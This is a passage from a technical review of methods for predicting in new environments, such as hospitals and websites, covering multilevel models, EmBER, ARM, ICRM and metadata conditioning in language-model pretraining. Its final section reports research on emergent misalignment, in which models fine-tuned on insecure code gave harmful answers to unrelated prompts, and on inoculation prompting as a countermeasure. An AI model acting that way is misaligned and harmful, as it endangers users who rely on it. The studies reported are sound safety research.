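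The first simulation had 50 training and 50 test environments with 1,000 observations each, and each environment added a constant to the outcome. The random-intercept model came close to the lowest possible average risk, while the other methods fell further behind as the constant effect grew stronger. The model assumes that the inputs are independent of the environment's effect, but both inputs in this simulation are correlated with it. A model that relied fully on this assumption would ignore the information the inputs carry about that effect and could not reach the optimum. Pooled training can use this information, so in theory it should have come closer. In a second simulation, the environment also changed a slope. The random-intercept model again had the lowest risk, but it was near the optimum only when the constant effect was larger than the effect on the slope.

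In Slavutsky and Blei's version of Colored MNIST, colour affects the label. The probability of label 1 is 75% for even digits and 25% for odd ones, plus or minus r percentage points depending on the digit's colour. In training r was between 10 and 20, and some test environments reversed its sign or set it to zero. The random-intercept model's accuracy was closest to the best possible in every test environment, and they conclude that it retained useful information about colour. However, predicting 1 for every even digit and 0 for every odd one gives the best possible accuracy in all these environments, because a shift of 20 points never moves either probability across 50%. That rule ignores colour, so this test cannot show whether retaining colour helps.

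The third experiment used four laboratory assays that test whether molecules are active. Each environment was a group of molecules with the same core structure. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the log loss of assigning every molecule the same probability, if the more common outcome's share of the test set equalled the model's accuracy.

| Assay | Accuracy, pooled training | Accuracy, best invariance method | Accuracy, random intercept | Log loss, random intercept | Log loss, constant prediction |
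|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 81.0% | 88.4% | 90.8% | 0.319 | 0.307 |
| PCBA-686979 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.508 | 0.459 |
| PCBA-504332 | 64.9% | 72.8% | 86.6% | 0.425 | 0.394 |
| PCBA-686978 | 65.4% | 72.7% | 77.1% | 0.619 | 0.538 |

The apparently large gains over pooling are uncertain because pooled accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points on the first assay and 25 on the third. The random-intercept model's accuracy on the second and third assays was the same in every run to three decimal places. A model that always predicts "inactive" would show the same pattern, so the random-intercept model may have learned little more than how rare active molecules are. A comparison with a constant prediction would show whether it did, but Slavutsky and Blei do not include one.

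The last experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and a small network with two convolutional layers. The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss at the held-out hospitals. A small network allows a fair comparison between methods, but the result may not apply to the larger networks most researchers use on these images.

### Weighting the training environments by the input

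A random-intercept model assumes that a hospital's intercept is unrelated to its patients' features. This is often false, as when the hospital with more opacities also diagnosed more readily. The features then contain information about the hospital's intercept. In *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose EmBER, a method that uses this information.

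EmBER assumes that each environment has its own mix of hidden states, but that each state relates to the inputs and outcomes in the same way everywhere. The sepsis flag fits this assumption because it is equally reliable in both hospitals and only the prevalence of sepsis differs. EmBER averages the training environments' predictions, weighting each by P(e | x), as in the formula for a known environment whose label is hidden.

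For a flagged patient, the two hospitals' predictions are 79% and 95%. The flag marks 34% of patients in the first hospital and 66% in the second, so if the hospitals are equally large, a flagged patient comes from the second with probability 66%. Weighting each prediction by the probability that the patient comes from that hospital gives 90%, which is correct for the two hospitals together, while equal weights would give 87%. In a similar example, Slavutsky and colleagues prove that with the correct weights the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number of training environments m grows, while equal weights leave a bias that adding environments does not remove.

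EmBER trains four neural networks together to estimate these quantities. The first estimates P(e | x) and the second estimates P(y | x, e). The third infers a distribution for the hidden state from the input, outcome and environment, and the fourth predicts the outcome from that state. "Empirical Bayes" means estimating the prior distribution of the hidden state from the data instead of choosing it in advance.

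The weighted average mathematically equals the ideal pooled prediction for the training mix. In the sepsis example, pooled training would also give 90%. EmBER's advantage over pooling must therefore come from using limited data better, which fits the simulations. With six training environments of 500 observations each, EmBER reached 92.8% accuracy and pooled training 57.7%, while the best possible was 93.4%. With 36 environments, and so six times as much data, EmBER reached 93.2% and pooled training 93.1%. EmBER does depend on the weights, since its accuracy with 36 environments fell to 64.3% when Slavutsky and colleagues replaced them with equal weights at the test stage.

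They also tested EmBER on three real tasks.

- In separating quasars from stars, with regions of the sky as environments, accuracy was 92.1%, compared with 89.7% for pooled training. EmBER gave the largest weight to the same training region for every test object, and the brightness of objects in that region was most similar to the test data.
- In detecting colorectal cancer from gut bacteria in a new study cohort, log loss fell from 1.685 to 0.850. But predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.693, so neither model's probabilities were useful. Accuracy was 59.1% and 58.7%.
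- In predicting sepsis in intensive care, AUROC was 0.740, compared with 0.692 for pooled training and 0.724 for IRM. The difference from IRM was not statistically significant.

In the sepsis task, an environment was a combination of data source and type of intensive-care unit, and only one combination was held out. The held-out unit may share a hospital system with some of the training units, so the result is weaker evidence about new hospitals than the task's name suggests. EmBER's central assumption also cannot be checked directly because the states are hidden, as Slavutsky and colleagues acknowledge.

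### Multilevel models in clinical prediction

Medical statisticians have used multilevel models for much longer, often on data from many hospitals or studies. In *A framework for developing, implementing, and evaluating clinical prediction models*, Debray, Moons and colleagues (2013) pointed out that baseline risk often differs between studies and that little guidance existed on applying an averaged model to new populations.

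*Prediction models for clustered data* (Bouwmeester, Twisk and colleagues, 2013) tested a random-intercept model on new environments. The models predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data on 1,642 patients of 19 anaesthetists, and were tested on 1,458 patients of 19 other anaesthetists at the same hospital. In this test, AUROC was 0.67 for the random-intercept model and 0.68 for ordinary pooled regression. For the original anaesthetists, however, using each one's estimated intercept raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69.

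The anaesthetists in this study differed only moderately. The variance of their intercepts was 0.15, at which averaging would lower the earlier patient's risk only from 88.1% to 87.5%. The pooled model may also have benefited because its coefficients partly reflect differences between anaesthetists. Its estimated effect of volatile anaesthetics was −0.03, compared with 0.19 in the model with anaesthetist intercepts, probably because anaesthetists who used them more often had, for other reasons, fewer patients with nausea. Including this difference in the coefficient can improve predictions for new anaesthetists if the same association holds among them.

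Bouwmeester and colleagues set the new anaesthetists' intercepts to zero, which gives the risk for an average anaesthetist rather than the average risk over anaesthetists. Pavlou and colleagues repeated their simulations to measure how much this difference matters. They trained models on 1,000 patients from 20 of 100 simulated centres and tested them on the other 80. The table shows the calibration slope, which is 1 for well-calibrated predictions and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. The degree of clustering is σ²/(σ² + π²/3), the share of unexplained variation that lies between centres.

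| Clustering | Intercept set to zero | Averaged over intercepts | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 15% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Averaging corrects the error, but it produces almost the same calibration as ignoring the centres. The theory predicts this similarity when there are enough centres for the pooled data to represent the population. The similarity makes the large advantages over pooling in Slavutsky and Blei's experiments more surprising, although those experiments used neural networks and much more complex inputs.

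In *Developing risk models for multicenter data using standard logistic regression*, Falconieri, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) concluded from simulations that pooling produced suboptimal predictions. But as they explained in a conference abstract of the same study (2018), their tests included new patients from the training centres, where a multilevel model can use each centre's own intercept. The disadvantage of pooling in those tests doesn't necessarily apply to new centres.

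The comparison also depends on what counts as good calibration. In Bouwmeester and colleagues' simulations with clustering of 15% or more, pooled regression was well calibrated over all patients together, while the random-intercept model with zero intercepts was well calibrated within centres. The results differ because the relation between features and risk is steeper within each hospital than in the combined population. An authority planning for many hospitals needs calibration over all patients, while a doctor comparing patients in one hospital needs calibration within that hospital. Wynants, Vergouwe and Van Huffel likewise recommend choosing the level of validation to suit the research question. With clustering of 20%, they found that centre-specific predictions were best both over all patients and within centres, but these predictions need outcomes from the centre itself.

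A model can therefore be well calibrated on average and still make large errors in individual hospitals. Among the 19 new anaesthetists, the gap between predicted and observed log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.34 for the pooled model and 0.38 for the random-intercept model. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, note that calibration often varies between centres and present plots that account for this.

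Modellers can reduce these errors if a recorded feature of the hospital explains part of its intercept. Pavlou, Ambler and Omar (2021), in *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster*, simulated cases in which intercepts were correlated with a patient feature or with the size of the centre. Standard random-intercept models were then poorly calibrated for new centres. Adding the centre's average of that feature, or its size, as a predictor improved calibration and discrimination. If 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's have an opacity, the added predictor would be the share of each hospital's patients with one. Calculating this share for a new hospital requires X-rays from many of its patients, but no diagnoses.

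## Inferring the new environment from its unlabelled data

A new hospital supplies no outcomes for training, but it usually has unlabelled X-rays. A model that receives a batch of them, along with the X-ray to classify, can estimate the distribution of the hospital's inputs and adjust its rule. The batch stands in for the missing environment label and can be more useful than the new hospital's name, because a learner can compare the X-rays with those from the training hospitals. The aim is to find the best rule for that hospital rather than one compromise rule for all hospitals.

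### Recovering hospital C's rule

In the example of the opacity (X1) and the scanner mark (X2), the two features agree with each other in 70% of patients in A, 65% in B and 30% in C. They agree when both are right about the outcome or both are wrong. If X1 is right for 75% of patients and X2 for a fraction r, and the two are independent given the outcome, then

agreement = 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r,

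so r = 2 × agreement − 0.5. For C this gives r = 0.1, so the learner should reverse the mark, which gives 90% accuracy, the best possible there. The calculation uses no outcomes from C.

This inference does use the environment labels from training, because they are needed to learn that the opacity (X1) is equally reliable in A and B while the mark (X2) is not. A learner with only the pooled data would not know which feature's reliability to hold fixed. If it assumed that the mark kept its pooled reliability of 85%, it would conclude from the same 30% agreement that the opacity is right for only 21% of patients. It would then follow the mark and be right for 10% of them.

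The estimate of r is also less precise when the batch is small. Its standard error is 2√(0.3 × 0.7 / n), which is about 0.2 with 20 patients and 0.02 with 2,000. Reversing the mark is best when r is below 0.25, and using the opacity alone is best when r is between 0.25 and 0.75. With 20 patients from C, a learner that acts on its estimate reverses the mark in 77% of batches and uses the opacity in nearly all the others, so its average accuracy on later patients is about 86%. In hospital D, where the pooled rule is already the best one, the same learner would average about 82% instead of 85%, because errors in the estimate sometimes make it drop a useful mark.

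### Marginal transfer learning

In this example, a person worked out the formula that links the inputs to the rule. Marginal transfer learning tries to learn that link from the training environments. The 2011 paper that first formulated domain generalization introduced the method, and Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, developed it further. The predictor is a function f(P̂, x), where P̂ is the observed distribution of inputs in the patient's environment, also called the marginal distribution. With N training environments and nₑ examples from environment e, the learner solves

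minimize over f: (1/N) Σₑ (1/nₑ) Σᵢ loss( f(P̂ₑ, xᵢ), yᵢ ) + λ‖f‖²,

where the last term penalizes complicated functions. The environment labels determine which inputs make up each P̂ₑ.

Blanchard and colleagues use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. Their kernel multiplies the similarity of two inputs by the similarity of the two environments' input distributions. A prediction therefore depends mostly on training patients who resemble the new patient and whose hospitals resemble the new hospital. All patients from one hospital share the same P̂ₑ, so five hospitals provide only five examples of how the rule depends on the distribution, however many patients they have.

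Blanchard and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor of this kind matches the best rule for each environment if P(x) determines P(y | x). When two environments have the same inputs but different rules, the predictor can only average over them. Their original application, flow cytometry, comes close to meeting the condition. A pathologist separates one type of cell from the rest by drawing boundaries on scatter plots of a patient's cells. The pathologist sees only unlabelled measurements, so the right boundaries must be recoverable from them. A biopsy result, by contrast, contains information that the X-rays may lack.

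They report better results than pooled training, both on synthetic data and in three real applications. Zhu and colleagues treat an unlabelled sample as one kind of metadata, so their bounds on the value of metadata also apply here. Their Amazon experiment, which used a person's other reviews as metadata, tested this idea.

### Adaptive risk minimization

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, applied the approach to neural networks. Their method, ARM, rehearses the arrival of a new environment throughout training:

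1. Pick a training environment at random and draw a batch of examples from it.
2. Adapt the model using the inputs in the batch, without their outcomes.
3. Predict the outcomes for the same batch with the adapted model, then update both the model and the adaptation procedure to reduce the loss.

At deployment, the model adapts to a batch from the new environment as it did in training, then classifies the batch. One version, ARM-CML, computes a vector from each input and gives the classifier the average of these vectors. Another, ARM-BN, uses the network's batch-normalization layers, which rescale internal values using their mean and variance. Ordinary networks reuse the statistics stored during training, while ARM-BN recalculates them for each batch.

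One test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in which each writer is an environment. Some characters could be a "2" or an "a", depending on the writer. In one example, the adapted model read such a character correctly after receiving 50 of the writer's characters, but not after receiving two. Another test used CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, in which each kind of corruption is an environment. The writers and corruptions used for testing did not appear in the training data.

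| Method | FEMNIST, average | FEMNIST, worst writer | CIFAR-10-C, average | CIFAR-10-C, worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 80.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Batch statistics at deployment only | 81.1% | 66.9% | 79.4% | 62.5% |
| ARM-BN | 85.7% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 71.1% |

The method in the middle row needs no environment labels, because its training batches mix all the environments. The difference between the last two rows therefore measures how much the labels help. On average, they add 4.6 points for handwriting but only 1.5 for corrupted photographs, where most of the average gain comes from recalculating the statistics. For the worst environment, they add 5.7 points for handwriting and 8.6 for photographs. Group DRO, with writers as groups, reached only 58.1% on the worst new writer, which is lower than pooled training achieved.

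Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected adaptation to help, so the results do not show how often it helps elsewhere. They also acknowledge that an unlabelled batch is useless if P(x) and P(y | x) vary independently of each other.

### In-context risk minimization

Averaging over a batch can obscure the few examples that matter most for a particular prediction. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) instead give the model all the earlier inputs individually. Their method, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), uses a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. Each training sequence comes from one environment, and the network predicts the outcome for every input from that input and the unlabelled ones before it, which form its context. In a new environment, the context grows as inputs arrive one by one.

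The first input in every training sequence has no context, so the network also learns to predict without context, and in theory it then behaves like the pooled predictor. Gupta and colleagues prove that, as the context grows, the network's loss approaches that of a model given the environment label, provided that the context eventually reveals everything about the environment that affects the prediction. Unlabelled inputs from a known environment can satisfy this condition, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

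The table shows average accuracy in new environments. Tiny ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs. For "mixed training", Gupta and colleagues built the training sequences from all environments together, which removes the information in the labels.

| Dataset | Pooled training | ARM, no context | ARM, 100 inputs | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 inputs | ICRM with mixed training, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
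| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 36.5% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 30.8% | 31.0% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The handwriting result supports the explanation for why the method works. ICRM gains nine points from the context, almost all from the first 25 characters, and loses seven points if the training sequences mix writers. The rotated digits show the same pattern with smaller effects.

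The largest gain over pooled training, on Camelyon17's hospital images, is not evidence that a model can infer a new hospital's rule from its images. ICRM is already 23 points better before it has seen any other image from the new hospital, and the context then lowers its accuracy slightly. Mixed training does about equally well, so knowing which hospital an image came from did not help. The transformer architecture does not explain the gain either, since it reached only 50.1% when trained without context. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features.

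Gupta and colleagues also show that context can help a model learn a stable relation that it would miss with pooled training. Suppose the outcome depends on a patient's X1 and on the environment's average of X2. A model given only the patient's own X1 and X2 gets the weight on X1 wrong if X1 and X2 are correlated. If the model is also given the average, it can learn the same correct weights in every environment. Pavlou and colleagues used the same remedy when they added a centre's average to a random-intercept model.

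### When the batch does not reveal the rule

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) proves that a batch can improve the prediction for x only if two conditions hold. First, the environment must carry information about the outcome beyond what x provides, which rules out pure covariate shift. Second, the batch must carry information about the environment beyond what x provides. If the border of a single scan already identifies the scanner, for example, more scans add nothing. The two conditions are sufficient when the batch completely identifies the environment, but not in general.

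Developers can check both conditions on the training environments by comparing outcome predictions with and without the environment label as an input, and by comparing how well a classifier identifies the environment from a single input and from a batch. Müller and colleagues warn that a poorly fitted model can make either check misleading. Neither check tests whether the next hospital will resemble the training hospitals.

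Every method of this kind can fail when diagnostic practice changes. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different diagnostic habits, the X-rays have the same distribution in both, so even a million unlabelled X-rays would not show which diagnostic standard applies.

Even a visible change in the inputs can be ambiguous, as in this hospital example adapted from *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026). A laboratory value reflects a patient's severity of illness, which nobody records. In one new hospital, severity varies more between patients, and in another, the laboratory equipment is noisier. Both changes can increase the variance of the laboratory value by the same amount and leave the two hospitals with identical distributions of recorded inputs. The value has become more informative in the first hospital, but in the second, if the noise is large enough,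 a model fitted to the training data would do better without it. No rule based only on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both hospitals whether to use the value.

A batch can also mix environments. Suppose a regional centre reads X-rays from A and C in equal numbers, without hospital labels. The opacity and the mark then agree in 50% of patients, which implies that the mark is right half the time. The learner therefore ignores the mark and scores 75% in both hospitals, although it could have scored 90% in each if the batches had been separate.

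The first patient at a new hospital has no batch. ICRM then uses roughly the pooled rule, which is right for only 10% of patients in C. ARM can do much worse than the pooled rule, probably because it was not trained to predict without a batch. Its accuracy on rotated digits without one was 36.5%. The problem is short-lived where images arrive quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' streaming tests, ARM came close to its full accuracy after 10 rotated digits or 25 images from Tiny ImageNet-C. A hospital could also collect unlabelled X-rays before it starts using the model.

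Environments unlike any in training are a more lasting problem, because the learned link between an environment's inputs and its rule may not hold in them. Zuo and Wang tested a linear model whose coefficients depend on summary statistics of the environment's inputs. On bicycle rentals, with each day as an environment, it had a mean squared error of 30.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression. But when they used fixed summary statistics to predict incomes in American states, the model's error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression. Alaska's statistics lay far outside the range of the training states. Zuo and Wang therefore propose a more limited adaptation that uses the summary only to choose among features.

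Gupta and colleagues prove that in-context learning can work in some environments far from the training ones. They assume that the features follow a normal distribution within each outcome. Unlabelled data then reveal two clusters of patients but not which cluster is ill. The algorithm in their proof chooses the labelling that makes the new environment most similar to a training environment. It succeeds if the new environment is closer to a training environment than to any training environment with its two outcomes swapped. Otherwise, it can mistake the healthy cluster for the ill one.

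Hospital C fails a similar test. Suppose extra measurements let the learner find C's two clusters, one with opacities in 75% of patients and marks in 10%, the other with opacities in 25% and marks in 90%. The first cluster is the one with pneumonia. With the clusters labelled correctly, C differs from A by 80 percentage points in the mark and from B by 70. With the labels swapped, C differs from A by only 50 points, in the opacity. Choosing the closest match therefore reverses every diagnosis, and the model is right for 10% of patients.

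A system can at least detect that C is unfamiliar. Müller and colleagues measure the distance from a batch's summary to the nearest summaries in the training data, and switch from the most accurate model to a more robust one when that distance is too large. In the example, 20 patients would usually be enough. An alarm triggered when the features agree in nine or fewer of them would flag 95% of batches from C, 5% from B and 2% from A. The system could then use the opacity alone in C, for 75% accuracy, and keep using the mark in D, for 85%. The alarm cannot detect a change in diagnostic practice, because the inputs would look the same.

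### Using an effect of the outcome that stays the same

The calculation for C avoided the reversed diagnosis because it held the opacity's reliability fixed and let the mark's reliability change freely. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) turns this idea into a general method that allows P(y | x), and even the process that produces the outcome, to change across environments.

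For a yes-or-no outcome, the method needs a feature c that is an effect of the outcome. Let v₁(x) be the average of c among patients with other features x who have the outcome, and v₀(x) the average among those who do not. If v₁ and v₀ are the same in every environment, then

P(y = 1 | x) = [ average of c given x − v₀(x) ] / [ v₁(x) − v₀(x) ].

The learner estimates v₁ and v₀ from the labelled training data. It estimates the average of c given x from the new environment's data, which requires no outcomes. With the opacity as c and the mark as x, v₁ is 0.75 and v₀ is 0.25. In C, 30% of patients with a mark have an opacity, so the probability of pneumonia given a mark is (0.30 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25), or 10%, as before.

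The method can also recover a changed diagnostic standard if the records contain a stable effect of the diagnosis. Suppose doctors everywhere prescribe antibiotics to 90% of patients they diagnose with pneumonia and 10% of the others. If 58% of patients with an opacity receive antibiotics in a new hospital, its doctors must diagnose pneumonia in (0.58 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 60%, of such patients. This could help someone code old records, but it couldn't help a doctor who has yet to make a diagnosis, because antibiotics are prescribed after the diagnosis.

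Goddard and Xiang give sufficient conditions for the formula and its extension to more than two outcomes.

- With L possible outcomes, at least L − 1 recorded features must be direct effects of the outcome, and the way they arise must be the same in all environments, including the new one.
- The features in x must include every other direct cause of those effects and must not themselves be effects of the outcome.
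- The effects must differ enough between outcomes for the equations to have a single solution. With two outcomes, this means that v₁(x) and v₀(x) must differ.

The outcome can have unrecorded causes if they do not directly influence the chosen effects. The formula can also work when the conditions are not all met. For example, the scanner mark depends on how ill a patient is, which violates the second condition, but the formula still works because the mark and the opacity are independent given the outcome.

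The smaller the denominator, the more data the method needs. In the worked example it is 0.5, which doubles the sampling error. If the opacity were right for only 55% of patients, the denominator would be 0.1, and the standard error would be about 0.11 even with 2,000 patients from C.

Since the right features are usually unknown, the algorithm tries possible combinations of effects and other features. It favors combinations with a low estimated error in the new environment and penalizes those where an effect's average value, after accounting for x and the outcome, differs between training environments. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so large problems need a partial search.

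The guarantee limits how far the chosen classifier can fall short of the best valid combination. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error in the new environment ≤ error of the best valid combination + departures from invariance + estimation error + a sampling term.

Part of the sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples from the new environment. But one of the departures from invariance is the change in v₁ and v₀ from training to the new environment. Measuring this change requires outcomes from the new environment, so we cannot use the guarantee to certify a deployment in advance.

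Goddard and Xiang first tested the method in simulations with two outcomes and one stable effect. They changed the causes of the outcome sharply between training and test but kept its effects fixed, as the method assumes. The method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. They also tested it on a light tunnel, a tabletop device with sensors that measure coloured light passing through polarizers. The task was to classify the level of the green light as low, medium or high, and each environment restricted its brightness to a different range. The neural-network version of their method was more accurate than all the alternatives in each of the three test environments, where the ordinary models averaged at most about 50%.

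The light tunnel is a real physical system, but its sensors respond to light the same way in every environment. Hospitals change their equipment and procedures, so a relation that held in all the training hospitals may differ slightly in the next. Goddard and Xiang list the need for exact invariance as a limitation and leave approximate invariance to future work.

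## Showing source labels in training and then withdrawing them

Developers of language models have tried a simpler method, in which they give the model the source label as an input for most of training and then train without it for a while, so that the finished model can work when the label is missing. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a document. Most of its documents come from the web, so the environments are websites, and the label is the web address, which already comes with the data. The label can help because documents about the same businessman may be jokes on one site and biographies on another.

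### Metadata conditioning then cooldown

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, divide training into two stages.

1. For the first 90% of training, the domain name of the website stands before each document. The loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model uses the address but doesn't learn to predict it.
2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents come without addresses. The learning rate continues on its schedule from the first stage.

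The method, called MeCo, was compared with standard training on models of four sizes. The scores are averages over ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, with no web addresses in the prompts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2% | 59.8% |
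| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8% | 58.4% |

A model with 1.6 billion parameters needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7% with standard training, so MeCo used a third less data. On two other collections of web text, MeCo gained 1.1 and 0.8 points.

Without the cooldown, a model trained with addresses throughout scored only 50.3% when tested without them. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 37.2%, compared with 64.8% for standard training. Making 10% of the text unlabelled throughout training gave 56.4%, slightly less than keeping the unlabelled text for the end.

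Two of the ten tests, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, account for 85% of the one-point gain, and scores fell on three others. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of a standard run with three different sets of data, and the average score varied by only 0.1 points. But those three runs shared the first nine-tenths of training, so complete reruns would probably vary more.

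During the cooldown, the model minimizes the same loss as in pooled training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it would therefore reach the pooled prediction, whatever labels it was trained with before. In the pneumonia example, a model trained first with the labels of hospitals A and B and then without them would still rely on the scanner mark and fail in C. Like EmBER's advantage, any gain from MeCo must come from better use of limited data. The ten tests also don't separate familiar websites from new ones, so they show that the model works without the label but not that it works in a new environment.

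### Grouping documents by source

An address may help because its wording describes the site or because it marks which documents belong together. To separate these effects, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for every document from that site. The score was again 56.7%, so the grouping alone is apparently enough.

Coarser groups helped less. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%, and replacing all but the most common 0.2% of addresses with "unknown" gave 56.4%. Short topic descriptions written by another language model gave 56.6%, so grouping by content works about as well as grouping by source. Writing the descriptions took about as much computing as training the model. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups are worth more attention, or that grouping may help it organize what it learns,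 but haven't tested either idea.

The finished model still responds to addresses. Adding an invented address suited to each test, such as one for a made-up quiz site, raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%. On CommonsenseQA without worked examples, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The cooldown therefore teaches the model to do without the label but does not erase what the model learned from it. An invented address can work because the model reads it as text. If sites were labeled with random strings instead, a new site's label would be as uninformative to the model as the name of a new hospital.

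### The artificial-grammar study

Nobody knows exactly what the source determines in real web text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses sequences generated from artificial grammars. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, a rule replaces every symbol with two or three others. Each level uses one of two sets of rules, so there are 2⁵ = 32 grammars, and five binary labels identify the one that produced a sequence.

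Each model was trained with none, one, three or all five of these labels, which were blank in half of the training sequences. At test time, the model received the beginning of a sequence without labels and had to complete it grammatically.

| Labels shown in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
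| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Training with one or three labels raised accuracy by two to seven points in most cases with longer prompts. With five-symbol prompts, training with three or five labels nearly eliminated accuracy.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the formula for a hidden environment label. If j stands for the labels, x for the prompt and y for the continuation, then

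P(y | x) = Σⱼ P(j | x) P(y | x, j).

Labelled examples make the second factor, predicting the continuation under a known grammar, easier to learn. But they give the model no practice at the first factor, inferring the grammar from the prompt, because the label already identifies it. Without labels, the model benefits from the better second factor when the prompt is long enough to make the grammar obvious, but has to guess the grammar when the prompt is short.

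To check this, they trained simple classifiers to recover the labels from each network's internal values. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on networks trained with three or five labels, but clearly better than chance on the network trained without labels. After 50 to 100 symbols, the difference had largely disappeared.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If the models trained with labels were much worse at inferring the grammar, they should also be worse at predicting the next symbol near the start of a sequence. Yet after five symbols, the loss was 0.8867 without labels in training and 0.8866 with all five labels. Small errors may add up over a whole continuation, but Higuchi and colleagues don't show that they do. Their training also had no cooldown, a final stage without labels, since labelled and unlabelled sequences alternated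 until the end. A cooldown might fix the failure on short prompts by making the model practise inferring the source.

### Replications and larger models

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) could not reproduce MeCo's gain. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and averaged their scores on nine tests. With five worked examples in the prompt, MeCo and standard training both scored 46.7%. Without examples, MeCo scored 46.2% and standard training 46.7%. They mention differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons for not reproducing the gain.

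Addresses did help when 10% of the text, spread throughout training, lacked them. With five worked examples in the prompt, this version scored 47.8% and matched the standard model's final score after only 60 billion tokens. With no examples, it scored 46.9%, hardly more than standard training. The need for a long prompt agrees with the grammar study. Labels for three quality levels, or for 576 combinations of topic and format, brought no gain.

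Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up with the same set-up, that finer labels do help. Training with either an open-ended topic label or a quality score with about ten times as many levels gave a score of 47.3%, compared with 47.7% for addresses. Combining the address with the fine quality score sped up early training, but the final score was about the same as without labels. Both studies used each page's full address, which often summarizes the page's content, so the label identifies more than the website.

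As a control, the follow-up also placed before every text five new tokens that carried no information about the document. This raised the score to 47.1%, so some of the gain from labels may have nothing to do with the source. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers averaged three runs only for set-ups that had beaten standard training. In another variant, the topic label came after the document and the model learned to predict it. This also reached 47.3%, and it leaves nothing to withdraw because the model never uses the label as an input when predicting the text.

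It is unknown whether the gains hold at larger scale. The largest controlled comparison is still the one with 8 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens, where MeCo gained 0.6 points, and the gains in Gao and colleagues' table do not grow steadily with size. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, describes placing the content type, language, domain and source before the text in a run of about 17.6 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as in MeCo's main experiment. Developers have therefore adopted source labels at scale, but the report does not compare this run with one that left them out. A method that saves data may also be less useful when data are plentiful.

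### Naming an unwanted trait

Developers often fine-tune a language model, training it further on a smaller dataset to teach it a particular task. The dataset may also teach an unwanted trait. In *inoculation prompting*, developers pair the training examples with an instruction that asks for that trait, then remove the instruction at deployment. The instruction works like a source label that describes what is wrong with the source.

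Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained without an instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English once the instruction was removed, though often still in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitalization.

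They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training made these harmful answers very rare for three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so those trained on insecure code kept writing it.

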